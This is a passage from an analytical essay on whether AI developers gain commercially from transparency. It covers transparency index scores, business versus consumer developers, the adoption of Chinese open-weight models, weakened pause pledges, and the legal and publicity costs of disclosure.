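| Businesses | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Amazon | 68 |
| Both | Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | 30 |
| Consumers | Meta, Midjourney | 23 |

The gap is widest for information on how companies build their models, where the business-focused group earned about five times as many points as the others. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it. A consumer choosing a chatbot has much less use for a list of data sources.

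All four business-focused companies wrote their own reports for the index, which tends to raise scores. But Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote their own and averaged only 36, so this explains just a small part of the gap.

A bigger problem is that the averages leave out companies that declined to take part, including Cohere, which also sells mainly to businesses. One of these companies told the Stanford team that this type of transparency was not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies, the opposite of what the averages suggest. Amazon, meanwhile, scored slightly lower than Google. The pattern therefore depends on three companies, and it doesn't show that any of them made a sale because of its openness.

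Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that didn't. The signatories include xAI, which signed only part of the Code. Without IBM, the difference shrinks to about 4 points. The Code came out after the companies had chosen the models for scoring, and Wan and colleagues don't think it affected the scores. At most, the comparison suggests that companies willing to sign were already somewhat more open.

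In Liang and colleagues' experiment on Hugging Face, which came closer to measuring demand directly, detailed model cards had mixed effects on downloads. But those models were free, so the result provides little evidence about whether a business would pay more for a well-documented one.

American companies appear to have priorities other than transparency when they choose AI models. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two congressional committees published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. The report found that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving adoption (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). SemiAnalysis found that very few Chinese releases come with published safety results.

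The investigation looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that they used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), all three said they choose models based on performance, cost, latency (how quickly a model responds) and flexibility. Airbnb's chief executive had earlier described Alibaba's Qwen as "fast and cheap" when explaining why the company used it, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) noted in a letter to him.

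American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, handled 60% of the tokens in American requests on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. That figure leaves out models that companies run on their own computers. The Chinese models' share of spending is also smaller than their share of tokens. If the other 40% of tokens cost 30 times as much each, open-weight models would account for only about 5% of spending. Many customers still pay far more for American models, but these are often more capable as well as better documented, so the higher price can't be attributed to the documentation.

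Buyers may also need a developer's documents less when they can examine the model themselves. Uren reports that DoorDash treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and relies on overlapping safeguards. Unlike a small business such as the shop owner's, a business with engineers can download an open-weight model, test it on its own work and retrain it, which may be more useful to it than a 200-page card about somebody else's tests.

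Cursor may now stop using Chinese models, but its stated reason is "geopolitical risk" rather than poor documentation, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor's owner, SpaceX, develops the Grok models, so it also has a commercial reason to switch.

These three companies are not a random sample, and they were answering lawmakers worried about national security. Their answers don't prove that they ignored safety documents, but if documentation had been a major reason for choosing a model, it would have been obvious to mention it to a committee investigating risk.

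### How do rivals respond?

Wan and colleagues conclude that five of the biggest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) want to avoid a low transparency rank but have little reason to seek a high one. They would have a reason to compete over openness if it attracted customers. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit that works on AI safety. In the 2025 index they averaged 38 points, compared with 42 for the other eight companies, and all finished between fourth and ninth place.

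The companies' results on individual indicators partly support that reading. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. Given their total scores, they would be expected to match on only about 51 if the indicators each company met were unrelated. OpenAI met only two indicators that Anthropic did not, one on rewards for reporting flaws and one on deleting users' data. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures. The similarity could arise simply because some facts are easy for any large company to publish and others are sensitive for all of them.

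IBM's lead hasn't prompted its rivals to compete on transparency either. All five Forum members scored lower than before in the edition in which IBM set its record, and although the indicators had changed, there is no sign that any developer tried to match IBM.

Companies respond when somebody asks them for a particular fact and publishes the answer. An earlier study by Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they protect their models' weights from theft, although they had promised the White House that they would secure them. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed such measures, some of them for the first time because of the index. The two groups differ, so the figures don't measure a trend, but they suggest that a public comparison can lead companies to disclose information even when customers aren't demanding it.

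Competition can also weaken safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stop at the same time and on terms others can verify.

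A company that pauses alone may lose customers to its rivals, but it can publish a test result and still sell the model. The weakened pledges to pause are therefore good evidence that leading developers won't accept a large competitive disadvantage for safety, but only weak evidence about whether they will publish documentation. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks during the same period. American and European legal deadlines were approaching, so regulation is a more likely explanation than customer demand.

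### What does openness cost?

Developers most directly cite trade secrets as their reason for withholding information. Google told the Stanford team that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors work out how it builds its models. This is a reasonable argument for withholding a model's size or architecture. It is a much weaker argument for withholding a hallucination rate, because a competitor who knows how often a model is wrong learns very little about how to build it.

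Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency*, an advocacy group's analysis of older models, offers a related explanation. Startups that depend on selling access to their models may need secrecy, while large companies with other income can afford to be open. Its best example was Meta, whose Llama 3.2 scored 88.9 out of 100. But Meta became less open with Llama 4 while it still had its advertising income, which suggests that other income may allow a company to be open without giving it a reason to stay that way.

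Legal risk also discourages developers from disclosing more. Wan and colleagues argue that copyright lawsuits deter companies from describing their training data, and that publishing a model's risks could lead to legal claims from customers harmed by the model. A customer who lost money because of an incomplete report could quote OpenAI's finding about omitted obstacles to show that the company knew of the problem. By contrast, all 13 companies in the index publish their terms of use, which can help them defend themselves in court.

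A developer can avoid lawsuits and embarrassment by never running the test. Jin and colleagues cite economic research showing that sellers may choose not to measure their products' quality so that nobody can later demand the results. Publishing even a good result, such as a low hallucination rate, can be awkward, because customers may then expect the same measure for the next model and ask why it is missing. A company that had never reported a hallucination rate would face fewer such questions.

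The developers that report the most get the most bad publicity. Suppose two companies have equally reliable models, and every published test has a 10% chance of producing an embarrassing result. A company that publishes two tests has a 19% chance of at least one bad headline, while one that publishes twenty has an 88% chance. Readers who count headlines will conclude that the second company's model is worse.

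Similarly, the more open company got worse coverage over factual errors in 2026. When OpenAI disclosed that the free version of ChatGPT had become less accurate, Infobae put the increase in errors in its headline. Google told Mashable that its own error rates were falling, but had not published them.

### Business suppliers and frontier developers

Transparency is a plausible selling point for companies that sell mainly to businesses. IBM treats it as one, and the high scores of Writer and AI21 Labs fit the idea that business customers ask for more information. These companies also don't have the most capable models, so they need to attract customers in other ways and probably have fewer technical secrets to protect. What they gain from openness is still unknown, but contract data could show whether buyers choose the better-documented of two models with similar prices and abilities.

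There is little sign that frontier developers, which build the most capable models, win customers by being more open than their rivals. They compete mainly on ability and price, and they face most of the legal risk and bad publicity from disclosure because so many people use and write about their models. They still publish long system cards, but their own safety policies, outside pressure and the law can explain this even if buyers don't reward it.

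Purchasing rules could reward transparency by denying sales to developers that disclose too little. So far, the best-known American rules and proposals concern a model's country of origin instead. The federal government banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems in October 2026, and the House chairmen want to exclude all Chinese models from federal contract work, according to Mint. Such rules would allow an undocumented American model while excluding a well-documented Chinese one.

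A hospital could instead consider only chatbots with results from a specified hallucination test, run on the version and settings the hospital intends to use. A supplier that provided no results would then lose the contract, a stronger penalty than the $3 price in the example. The hospital would also have to check the results itself or pay someone independent to do so, because otherwise the worst supplier could report the best score.
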